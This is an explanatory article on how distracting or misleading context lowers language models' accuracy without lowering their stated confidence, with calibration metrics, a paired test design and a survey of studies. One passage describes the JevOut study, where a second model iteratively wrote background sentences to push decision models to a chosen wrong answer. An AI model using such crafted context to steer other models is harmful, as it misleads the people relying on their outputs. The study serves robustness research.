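# Irrelevant Context and Confidently Wrong Answers in Language Models

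## What confidence and distraction mean in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use it mostly by writing a question and reading the continuation as the answer. A distractor is text in the model's input that does not help answer the question and may lead the model to a wrong answer. Researchers study distractors because one irrelevant sentence can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and because the model's confidence, a number that should help users spot wrong answers, does not always fall when its accuracy does.

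*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a small arithmetic problem in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. The question is how many apples Elsa and Anna have together. Anna has 7, so the answer is 12, but a distracted model would add the irrelevant peaches and answer 16. Shi and colleagues recorded real errors of this kind. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. When they inserted a sentence saying that her mother's monthly rent is $10, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family subtracted the rent and answered $66. It made the same mistake under all three prompting methods shown for that problem. The distracting text in both examples is merely irrelevant, as it is in GSM-IC, the benchmark of school math problems from the same work.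 Other distractors support a wrong answer or contradict another passage in the input.

### Where an answer comes from

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and on the input, which includes the question, any documents and the answer so far. Every input token enters the calculation. No label marks Liz's peaches as irrelevant, so their influence on the answer depends on what the model learned in training.

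An answer that rests on the parameters alone, with no documents supplied, is a closed-book answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step: the system fetches documents and places them in the model's input before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors, lists of numbers that stand for their content, and selects the passages whose vectors match the question's best. A generator, here a language model with 400 million parameters, then reads the question and a passage joined together. In one version of the system the generator does this separately for each retrieved passage, and the system weights the results by how strongly the retriever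 favored each one:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

On Natural Questions, a test made from real Google searches, this version matched a reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best closed-book model in the comparison, with 11 billion parameters, reached 36.6%. The gain explains why search is now so often added to language models, but search is also the most common way for a distractor to enter the input. The retriever scores how well a passage matches the question, and a passage can match well on names and subject without containing the answer. Many systems now put several passages into a single input, and the main experiments of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, used three. A useless passage can then appear next to the gold passage, the one that contains the answer.

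When a search fails, a language model can still answer from its parameters. The system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. A model given documents therefore always has two sources, the documents and its parameters, and a poor passage can displace a correct answer that the model would have given without any documents.

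### Four ways to read confidence

Confidence in this field means a number, usually between 0 and 1, that goes with an answer. Researchers obtain it in four main ways.

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability of the answer tokens. If the answer has several tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of their probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.73. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and the probability is split between the wordings. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to produce a letter. Token probabilities can also mislead when the model writes out its working. Once it has written 65 + 15 − 4 − 10, the token for 66 is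 the correct next step and may get a probability close to 1, although the model made its mistake earlier, when it included the rent in the sum.

Verbal confidence is a probability that the model states in words or figures alongside its answer, such as "61%" or "medium confidence", the examples in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). A survey, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), distinguishes asking for it in the prompt from fine-tuning the model (training it further) on target confidence values. Words must be converted into numbers before scoring, and the numbers chosen affect the score. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, count "high" as 0.70 and "very high" as 1.00, so on their scale a wrong answer with "very high" confidence receives the largest possible penalty.

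A third signal, P(True), comes from asking the model to judge its own answer. The prompt repeats the question, shows the proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. Twenty worked examples made it reasonably reliable. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

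Sampling agreement measures confidence without requiring any judgment from the model. One gives the model the same input repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. If the model answers "12" in 14 of 20 samples, agreement is 0.70. Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers per problem and kept the majority answer, a technique called self-consistency. A refinement, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and then measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

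The four measures require different access to the model. Token probabilities and P(True) both need the model's internal probabilities. Anyone running an open model can read these, but a company selling access to its model may hide them. Abbasli and colleagues note that for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, researchers can get only the probabilities of the chosen tokens and of the 20 most likely candidates at each position. That is enough for P(True) as long as both option letters are among the 20. Verbal confidence and sampling agreement need only the text of the answers, so they work with any model, although sampling 20 answers takes roughly 20 times as much computation as producing one.

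### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right. Formally, for every confidence level α:

P(answer is right | confidence = α) = α

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The model is overconfident at that level if only 60% are right, and underconfident if 95% are. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single wrong answer at 0.8 doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, since one in five should be wrong.

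A model can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration in neural networks had worsened even as their classification errors fell. The paper's favored remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number, fitted on separate data, before turning them into probabilities. Large language models at first looked better. Kadavath and colleagues found theirs well calibrated on a wide range of lettered multiple-choice questions. Models further trained on human preferences appeared badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests.

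### Three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9 and three are right, its accuracy is 0.6 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3. If it gives five more with confidence 0.6 and two are right, the gap is 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.25. Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the level above which calibration counts as unsatisfactory. For the four open models they tested with retrieved Wikipedia passages, the average ECE of verbal confidence was above 0.4.

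ECE can hide the effect of distractors because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 0.8 confidence to its answers on 100 plain questions and gets 95 right, then gives 0.8 to its answers on 100 questions with a distractor and gets 65 right. Its overall accuracy is exactly 80%, so the ECE is zero, even though the model is overconfident on the questions with a distractor. Binning choices also differ between papers. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of ten bins, while others cut the scale into ten equal intervals, so small differences between published ECE values mean little.

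The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

In the same ten answers, the three right ones at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each. At 0.6, the two right ones contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 3.05, so the Brier score is 0.305. Lower is better, and giving 0.5 to every answer scores 0.25, so this model does worse than one that always gives 0.5. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and a weak model can score well. Kadavath and colleagues observed that their smallest models did so on a programming test because nearly all their programs were wrong, which made failure easy to predict.

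AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = P(confidence of a right answer > confidence of a wrong answer)

Five of the ten answers are right and five are wrong, which makes 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, lower confidence in 4, and equal confidence in 12. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60. Chance gives 0.5.

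AUROC depends only on the order of the answers by confidence, so a model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly overconfident. The table compares the ten answers above with two other invented sets. The model gets five of ten right in every set.

| Ten answers, five right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 (three right), five at 0.6 (two right) | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
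| Five at 0.95 (all right), five at 0.85 (all wrong) | 0.45 | 0.363 | 1.00 |
| Ten at 0.5 (five right) | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

In the second row, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, but average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is only 0.50. A user who knew the cutoff lay between 0.85 and 0.95 could separate the right answers from the wrong ones, but a user who takes 0.85 at face value will believe five false answers. The confidences in the third row are perfectly calibrated but don't help a user choose which answers to trust.

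Real models show the same split in a milder form. When Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on Natural Questions with retrieved passages, it had an AUROC of 0.754, which is a fair ranking, but an ECE of 0.488. Abbasli and colleagues applied temperature scaling to Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions and cut its ECE from 0.539 to 0.016. Its AUROC stayed at 0.617 because the scaling shifted all the confidence values without changing their order. Newer models still have the problem. In the same tests, the verbal confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.342 on Natural Questions.

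### Deciding whether to check an answer

Suppose Lucy, from the bank problem, has an assistant program read her notes and report her balance. She has a $70 bill to pay, and paying late costs $30. She would pay $3 to avoid looking up the balance herself. Since 10% of $30 is $3, checking is worth it when the chance of an error is above 10%, so she checks any answer with confidence below 0.9.

The note about Lucy's mother's rent gets into the input, and the assistant reports $66. If its confidence has dropped to 0.6, Lucy looks up the balance, finds $76 and pays the bill, and the error has cost her $3. If its confidence is still 0.95, she puts the bill off and pays the $30. If the assistant is right only 60% of the time when such notes are present, each answer she leaves unchecked costs her $12 on average. A stricter threshold would not help, because the distracted answers have the same confidence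 as the sound ones. She would have to check everything, and then the assistant would save her no work. Software that passes on any answer above a set confidence has the same problem, and nobody is there to notice that $66 looks odd.

Liu and colleagues observed this pattern in two open models. When they put two passages supporting a wrong answer next to the gold passage, ECE rose, but average verbal confidence stayed close to its level with the gold passage alone. Confidence can respond better to context, at least after special training. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a model to estimate, before answering, the probability that it would get a question right. The estimate rose when they supplied relevant source material and responded appropriately to incorrect or distracting hints in math problems.

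## Measuring how often added context makes a model confidently wrong

Lucy's $66 balance was one confident error caused by a distractor. To find out how common such errors are, a researcher has to compare the model's answers to the same question with and without the distractor. Average accuracy and average confidence over a whole test do not show which answers changed or how confident the model was in the ones that went wrong.

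### The paired design

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question without the distractor, and record the answer and its confidence.
2. Ask every question again in a new session with the distractor added. Keep the question, the model's settings and the way of reading confidence the same, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Mark both sets of answers against the same reference answers.
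4. Sort the questions into four groups according to the two marks.

The table gives each group an invented count, for a test of 100 questions.

| Group | Without the distractor | With the distractor | Questions (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-right | right | right | 55 |
| Right-wrong | right | wrong | 25 |
| Wrong-right | wrong | right | 5 |
| Wrong-wrong | wrong | wrong | 15 |

The model gets 80 questions right without the distractor and 60 with it. Adding the distractor changes 25 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right.

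The two accuracies alone do not determine these counts. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the limits for a model that answers the same problems in two presentations, with accuracies A₀ and A₁. The share of problems it gets right both times can be anywhere from max(0, A₀ + A₁ − 1) to min(A₀, A₁). For accuracies of 0.80 and 0.60, that range is 0.40 to 0.60, so the distractor could have spoiled between 20 and 40 right answers per 100 questions. A flip rate alone is also incomplete, because it does not separate questions the model gets right both times from those it gets wrong both times. A model that gets every question wrong both times has a flip rate of zero, the same as a model that gets every question right.

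The wrong-wrong group can also hide an effect. If the assistant had first answered $80 and then $66 when the rent was in the input, the distractor would have changed the answer, but the question would still count as wrong-wrong.

### The confidently wrong flip rate

The number that matters most to someone like Lucy is the share of good answers that turn into bad answers she would not check:

confidently wrong flip rate = (questions right without the distractor and wrong with it at confidence t or higher) ÷ (questions right without the distractor)

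The threshold t should be the confidence level at which somebody acts on an answer without checking it, which was 0.9 for Lucy. Suppose t is 0.8 in the invented test, and 20 of the 25 right-wrong answers have at least that confidence. The rate is then 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. Without the confidence condition, it would be 25 ÷ 80, or 31%.

The rate combines the share of right answers that turn wrong with a cutoff for high confidence. It is not an established metric, but researchers already use both parts. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), for instance, sorts answers into high and low confidence with cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.95.

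Now suppose that the model's mean confidence in the invented test is 0.85 without the distractor and 0.84 with it. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy grows from 0.05 to 0.24, almost entirely because accuracy fell. This gap is a lower bound on ECE. If w is the share of answers in a bin, then

ECE = Σ w × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin| ≥ |Σ w × (accuracy in bin − confidence in bin)| = |0.60 − 0.84| = 0.24

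The inequality holds because positive and negative gaps can cancel if one sums them before taking the absolute value. ECE with the distractor is therefore at least 0.24 for any choice of bins. It can be higher, as in the earlier invented set, which had an overall gap of 0.40 and an ECE of 0.45.

A second quantity to report is the change in confidence on flipped questions, which is confidence with the distractor minus confidence without it, averaged over the right-wrong group only. Averages for the whole test do not show this change. Suppose confidence on all 25 right-wrong questions had dropped from 0.85 to 0.65, and confidence on the other 75 had risen by about 0.05 each. Mean confidence would still be 0.84, accuracy 60% and the gap 0.24. But Lucy would check all 25 of the flipped answers, and the confidently wrong flip rate would be zero instead of 25%.

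The change in confidence is easy to misread because the two values belong to different answers, $76 in one run and $66 in the other. If the questions are multiple-choice and the model's probabilities are available, a researcher can also record how much probability each option gained or lost.

A hundred questions is a small test. Only the 80 that the model first answered correctly count in the denominator, and a rate of 25% on 80 questions has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 35%. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.9 percentage points for the share of matching answers in 200 pairs, when half of the pairs match.

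### Controls

**Sampling variation.** A model that picks its tokens with some randomness will change some answers even when the input stays the same. If it has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, then between two runs without any distractor, an average of 16 answers will change from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, although average accuracy is 80% in both runs. A second run without the distractor can correct for this. If 3 of the 80 right answers become confident errors in that run, a fair estimate of the distractor's share in the example is 17 of 80, or 21%, instead of 25%.

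Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of three to eight letters) in front of questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. One of their measures is the average fall in the chance of a right answer among the worst-hit tenth of the questions. Some questions land in that tenth by chance, so the measure would show a fall even if the added text had no effect. To correct for this, they simulated experiments using only the answers given without added text, where any change is noise, and subtracted the average of this noise from their results.

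Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but answers can still vary for other reasons if the second question follows the first in one conversation. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six open models this way. Each model answered a question, saw its own answer again with some inserted text, and answered once more. When the inserted text was only a request to double-check, 10.3% of the right answers turned wrong. The second turn caused these changes without any distractor, so the paired design uses a new session. The wording of the second turn also matters. In the conversations that *Not One Belief* (2026) examined, asking again corrected almost no wrong answers, while saying only "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without pushing them toward any particular alternative.

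**Neutral text of equal length.** Any added text makes the input longer, so a researcher needs a comparison text of the same length that lacks the feature under study. Hu and Qu used six reminder lines, such as a request to review the question carefully. These lines turned 19.7% of right answers wrong, compared with 66.5% for six lines that asserted a wrong answer. So nearly a third of the raw effect appeared even when the added lines made no claim about the answer.

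Length has to match closely because different lengths affect different questions. Zhang and colleagues found that even ten tokens of pseudo-words changed some answers. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the changes from ten tokens and from 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 across questions. The wording that introduces the text also has to match. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated Wikipedia text to yes-or-no questions about images. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers when the text had no introduction, and 42.0% when an introductory line described the text as possibly related to the image.

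**Position.** Wang and colleagues placed their text after the question, and Zhang and colleagues placed theirs before it, so their results are hard to compare directly. A single study can use several positions and report each one. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same retrieved documents in the search engine's order, in reverse and shuffled. Its score for each question is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the question's marks over the three orders. A question that is right in every order scores 1, and one that is right in two of the three scores about 0.06. Liu and colleagues randomized the order of their passages, which prevents one position from dominating the average but does not show whether position matters.

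The text before an answer affects the probability of the answer's tokens, even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four datasets, keeping the answers fixed and changing only the text before them when reading token probability. This changed the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between token probability and verbal confidence by 0.287 on average, about as much as the difference itself (0.304). A researcher who reads confidence with one prompt in the plain run and another in the distractor run could mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of the distractor.

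A distractor adds text before the answer, so some of the shift remains even when the prompts are otherwise identical. *LLM Microscope* (2025) sets out the expectation that irrelevant context should add little or no confidence over the baseline without context. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in the same partly finished reasoning with and without extra context, and found that it was lower on average without the extra context. A simple check is to ask the model to rate its original answer again with the distractor present. If the rating goes up, the distractor has raised confidence in a way that doesn't depend on changing the answer.

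### What distorts the figures

Refusals distort confidence scores, which usually leave them out. Suppose the model in the invented test declines 10 of the 25 right-wrong questions instead of answering them wrongly. It then gets 60 of the 90 questions it answers right, so its accuracy appears to be 67% instead of 60%. If mean confidence stays at 0.84, the gap shrinks from 0.24 to 0.17. Lucy is better off with a refusal than with a confident error, but she still loses ten answers that the model could give without the distractor.

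*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) left refusals out of its confidence scores. On an English test, the Brier score for one form of verbal confidence improved from 0.445 without documents to 0.139 with ten passages that did not contain the answer, while the score for sampling agreement worsened from 0.127 to 0.192. The same models refused more often when none of the passages helped, including on questions they could have answered. The scores with and without passages therefore cover different sets of answers, and the improvement in verbal confidence may come partly from the loss of difficult questions. Recording "refused" as a third outcome in both runs, alongside correct and wrong, avoids the problem. This produces nine groups instead of four but keeps every question in the count.

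Missing confidence values create a similar bias. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) had 1,166 usable values for verbal confidence and 2,451 for agreement between repeated answers. To compare the signals fairly, it used the 842 questions for which every signal was available.

When stated confidence values cluster, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the measured rate. Models tend to state round numbers, and *Rescaling confidence* measures this as the share of stated values that are multiples of five. If the 20 confident errors in the invented test all have a stated confidence of exactly 0.9, the rate is 25% with a threshold of "at least 0.9" and zero with "above 0.9". *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini chose the top rating of 5 in 91% of cases. With ratings this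 concentrated at the top, confidence has almost no room to rise when a distractor is added, and most pairs of a right and a wrong answer tie, which pulls AUROC toward 0.5. It helps to publish the rate at several thresholds, along with the full distribution of stated values.

A poor confidence signal can also look good when its values cluster. On the 842 questions, verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement between samples, yet agreement had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Verbal confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall share of right answers, which was 28%. In nine of the ten groups of questions, it never went above 0.50 after recalibration. With a threshold of 0.8, no answer in those groups would count as confident, so the confidently wrong flip rate would be zero, but no right answers would be accepted without checking either.

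Marking errors produce false flips. Liu and colleagues marked an answer right if it contained a reference answer as a substring, so "The deposits suggest $76, but after rent the balance is $66" would pass when the reference answer is 76. Distractors may well make this error more common by giving the model more to discuss, in which case substring matching would understate the damage. Requiring an exact match errs in the other direction. *Not One Belief* notes that two of its models usually copied a suggested answer word for word, whereas Mistral-7B put it inside a longer sentence, which an exact match would reject. Cao and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of 2,000 samples, which is fine for comparing accuracies of 60% and 80%, but the 7% disagreement is larger than some of the flip rates researchers want to measure.

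The flip rate also depends on how hard the questions are. On easy questions, a model usually puts high probability on the right answer, so the same distractors change fewer answers than they would on harder ones. Hu and Qu found that asserted wrong answers overturned 66.5% of right answers overall and 77.3% of those with an initial confidence below 0.9. A very hard test, however, leaves few right answers to overturn. GPT-4.1 looked stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it got only 3.8% of them right to begin with.

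Cao and colleagues report the share of all questions on which a model does at least as well with retrieved documents as without them. By that measure the invented test scores 75%, because 25 of its 100 questions get worse. Larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. Cao and colleagues explain that larger models answer more questions correctly from their parameters, so they have more right answers to lose. The confidently wrong flip rate removes that advantage of weak models by dividing only by the questions the model initially answered correctly.

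Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many answers change, because gains offset losses. Wang and colleagues found that unrelated text raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on one image benchmark by 0.1 percentage points but changed 9.0% of its answers. Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral Large 3 lost only 1.8 points on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, but an average of 51.6 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. One model's fragile questions can't serve as a test set for another model, since the average correlation between two models' changes on the MMLU-Pro benchmark was 0.00.

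### Studies that report confidence on flipped questions

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 report how confident a model was on the questions whose answers flipped, and most of those studies used misleading context.

Hu and Qu report the clearest figures. When inserted lines changed a model's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer had an average probability of 0.92, and its probability was above 0.9 in 77.1% of cases. The original right answers had averaged 0.90. The wrong option promoted by the inserted lines had a probability of only 0.06 beforehand and gained 0.79. Lines that named no speaker overturned 66.5% of right answers. If the 77.1% figure, an average over several conditions, also holds for that condition alone, the confidently wrong flip rate at a threshold of 0.9 would be about 51%. The models were small, between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and the inserted lines stated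 a wrong answer outright, which is a much stronger push toward error than a stray fact about rent.

*JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest published match to the confidently wrong flip rate. The study tested decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options, and kept only the questions that each model got right. A second language model then wrote background sentences meant to move the choice to one particular wrong option without changing the correct answer. It could try up to 64 additions per question, using the probabilities from earlier attempts to improve later ones. The table shows the share of initially right decisions that moved to the targeted wrong option.

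| Decision model | One neutral sentence | Best of up to 64 additions | Best of up to 64, wrong option at 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.2% | 61.4% | 45.1% |
| OpenSourceJev | 6.4% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| Von | 7.6% | 73.2% | 54.0% |
| Plain Qwen scorer | 8.4% | 64.9% | 60.4% |

The last column has the same form as the confidently wrong flip rate, with a threshold of 0.7 and the extra condition that the wrong answer must be the chosen one. But a question counts if any one of up to 64 additions succeeded, so the column measures how often a harmful addition exists and can be found, not how often an ordinary passage does harm. The neutral sentence is closer to ordinary text, but it had only one attempt, and Xu and colleagues give no confidence figures for its few successes. Human judges found 91.6% of a sample of their successful additions natural, without decisive evidence for another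 answer, and consistent with the original correct answer, so the additions fit the definition of irrelevant context fairly well.

Sampling gives similar results for misleading context. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) drew 15 answers per question from three open models, with and without passages that a language model had rewritten to contain false information. Uncertainty stayed low on questions where more than 60% of the answers were right without the passage and fewer than 40% were right with it. However, they calculated uncertainty from the least uncertain tokens in each response, which makes the models more likely to appear confident.

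Other results suggest some loss of confidence. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), language models graded answers and then had their verdicts challenged. Appeals to authority reversed 74% of the verdicts, and confidence fell in 95% of these reversals, by 7.1 points on average, but stayed between 70 and 100. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that output became less certain as the number of near-topic passages rose from zero to ten, but it averaged over answers instead of isolating those that changed. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) looked at wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly. In one setting, about 20% of a Mistral model's wrong answers had a certainty above 0.5, which is a low threshold for calling an answer confident.

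For plain irrelevant text that nobody has tuned to mislead, the best evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues measured the margin of each answer, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and found that unrelated text changed it in a nearly straight-line way:

margin with text ≈ a × margin without text + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on a benchmark about which objects an image contains, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. On the fitted line, a "yes" stays "yes" only if its original margin is above 1.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1.91, which is a probability of about 0.87 when one counts only "yes" and "no". Weaker "yes" answers become "no" with new margins between 0 and −1.05, so the probability of the new "no" is at most about 0.74. At her threshold of 0.9, Lucy would check every one of these answers. Individual answers scatter around the line, and this is a small image model with two possible answers, so a similar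 limit may not hold for a large model that writes out its reasoning first.

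## Irrelevant, misleading and conflicting context

Hu and Qu inserted lines that promoted a wrong option, and Wang and colleagues added unrelated Wikipedia text. Both kinds of text changed models' answers, but they should affect a model's confidence differently. Unrelated text gives no reason to change an answer, while text that supports another answer may give one, depending on how reliable its source is.

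### One question and several kinds of text

The answer to the question "In what year was Abraham Lincoln born?" is 1809. For this question, the table shows an example of each kind of text that a search might give the model.

| Kind | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Gold passage | Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky on February 12, 1809. |
| Off-topic text | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. |
| Near-topic passage | Lincoln's eldest son, Robert, was born in 1843. |
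| Misleading context | Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky in 1811. |
| Conflicting context | The gold passage and the misleading passage together |

Off-topic and near-topic text are both irrelevant context because they are true and don't change the correct answer. The misleading passage can also be conflicting context, even when it appears alone. If the model's closed-book answer is 1809, the passage contradicts what the model learned in training.

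Researchers use "relevant" and "irrelevant" to mean different things. Liu and colleagues sort passages into gold, counterfactual, relevant and irrelevant. Their "relevant" passages share people, relations or a theme with the question but do not contain the answer. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) call a passage relevant if it contains the answer and irrelevant otherwise, even if it names a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues use only "positive" and "negative", for passages with and without the answer.

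*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) introduces GRACE, a benchmark that changes only the facts supplied with a question. The facts come from Wikidata, a database of linked facts. The "clean" version has the right facts, the "broken" version lacks one fact needed for the answer, the "wrong branch" version has facts that lead to a wrong answer, and the "competing" version has both the right and the wrong facts.

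| Kind | Liu and colleagues | Amiraz and colleagues | Pham Van and Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | gold | relevant | clean |
| Off-topic text | irrelevant | irrelevant | none |
| Near-topic passage | relevant | irrelevant (related topic) | broken |
| Misleading context | counterfactual | irrelevant (hypothetical, negation or modal statement) | wrong branch |
| Two passages that disagree | gold plus counterfactual | relevant plus a passage naming a wrong answer | competing |

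### How far confidence should move

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a rational reader should have after reading a passage. *BASIL* (2025), a test of whether models agree with users too readily, uses it as the standard for judging changes of belief. For two possible answers, A and B, the rule is

P(A | text) ÷ P(B | text) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(text | A) ÷ P(text | B)]

The first bracket contains the reader's odds before reading. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the reader would be to meet this text if A were right with how likely that would be if B were right. Suppose a reader remembers 1809 with confidence 0.7, and the only other possibility is 1811.

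**Off-topic text.** The sentence about the Eiffel Tower is equally likely to appear whichever year is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.7.

The near-topic sentence about Robert Lincoln is also about equally likely under both birth years, so it should barely change confidence. It would be strong evidence against a year such as 1835, because Abraham Lincoln would then have become a father at 8. Near-topic text can therefore provide some evidence, but usually very little about the answers that are still plausible.

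**Misleading context.** Suppose a reader has confidence 0.7 in 1809 and 0.3 in 1811, then sees a source that is right 80% of the time and gives 1811. The source would give 1811 with probability 0.2 if the true year were 1809, and 0.8 if it were 1811. The odds for 1809 fall from 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33 to 2.33 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 0.58, a confidence of about 0.37. The reader should now answer 1811, with confidence 0.63. For confidence of 0.9 in 1811, the source would have to be right about 95% of the time.

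These figures assume only two possible answers. If ten wrong years are possible, each starting at 0.03, and the source picks among the wrong years at random when it errs, the probability of 1811 rises from 0.03 to 0.55 and that of 1809 falls to 0.32. A source naming a particular year is now stronger evidence, but it still doesn't justify the reader having a confidence of 0.9.

Two passages may disagree. In the earlier example with two possible years, one source might give 1809 and another 1811. If each is right 80% of the time and they are independent, their likelihood ratios for 1809 are 4 and 0.25. These cancel, and confidence in 1809 returns to 0.7. If the source for 1811 is right 90% of the time instead, confidence in 1809 drops to 0.51. Two independent 80% sources that both give 1811 would raise confidence in 1811 to 0.87, but if one copied the other, they count as a single source and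 confidence in 1811 is 0.63.

The reader needs some estimate of reliability to do any of this. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) works through the case of a source that states a probability, s, which an observer trusts with probability r. If the observer has no other evidence about two outcomes, its estimate should be

r × s + (1 − r) ÷ 2

A stated 90% from a source trusted at 0.6 should produce 0.74. Accepting the full 90% amounts to treating the source as infallible.

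Pham Van and Tran show that choosing a fixed policy for using retrieved passages requires knowing what share of them give a right answer. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0. A model whose closed-book answers are right 70% of the time scores 0.4 on average if it always ignores the passages. If it always follows them, it scores 0.8 when 90% of the passages are right and −0.4 when 30% are. Each policy's average score is a linear function of the share of right passages, so the best policy for one system can be a bad one for another.

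A large gap between a model's probabilities with and without a passage shows that the model and the passage conflict, but not which one is right. Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD, a method that gives the context more influence as this gap grows. With Llama-3.1-8B and wrong facts in the input, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 when the model's closed-book answer was right and 0.367 when it was not. In 267 cases where the facts were wrong and the closed-book answer was right, AdaCAD answered 69.7% wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, the same model answered 19.9% wrongly and mostly declined to answer.

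### Where the kinds overlap

A near-topic passage can imply a wrong answer without stating it. "Lincoln was 30 when his eldest son was born in 1843" does not give Lincoln's birth year, but subtraction gives 1813. (He was 34.) A search for the string "1813" would miss this sentence, and a researcher could easily label it merely near-topic.

Artificial "hard negatives", passages written or selected to look useful without containing the answer, often name a wrong answer. Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write four types. Only the "related topic" type resembles the sentence about Robert Lincoln. Of the other three, one describes a hypothetical situation with a different answer, one names a wrong answer while denying it, and one presents a wrong answer as uncertain.

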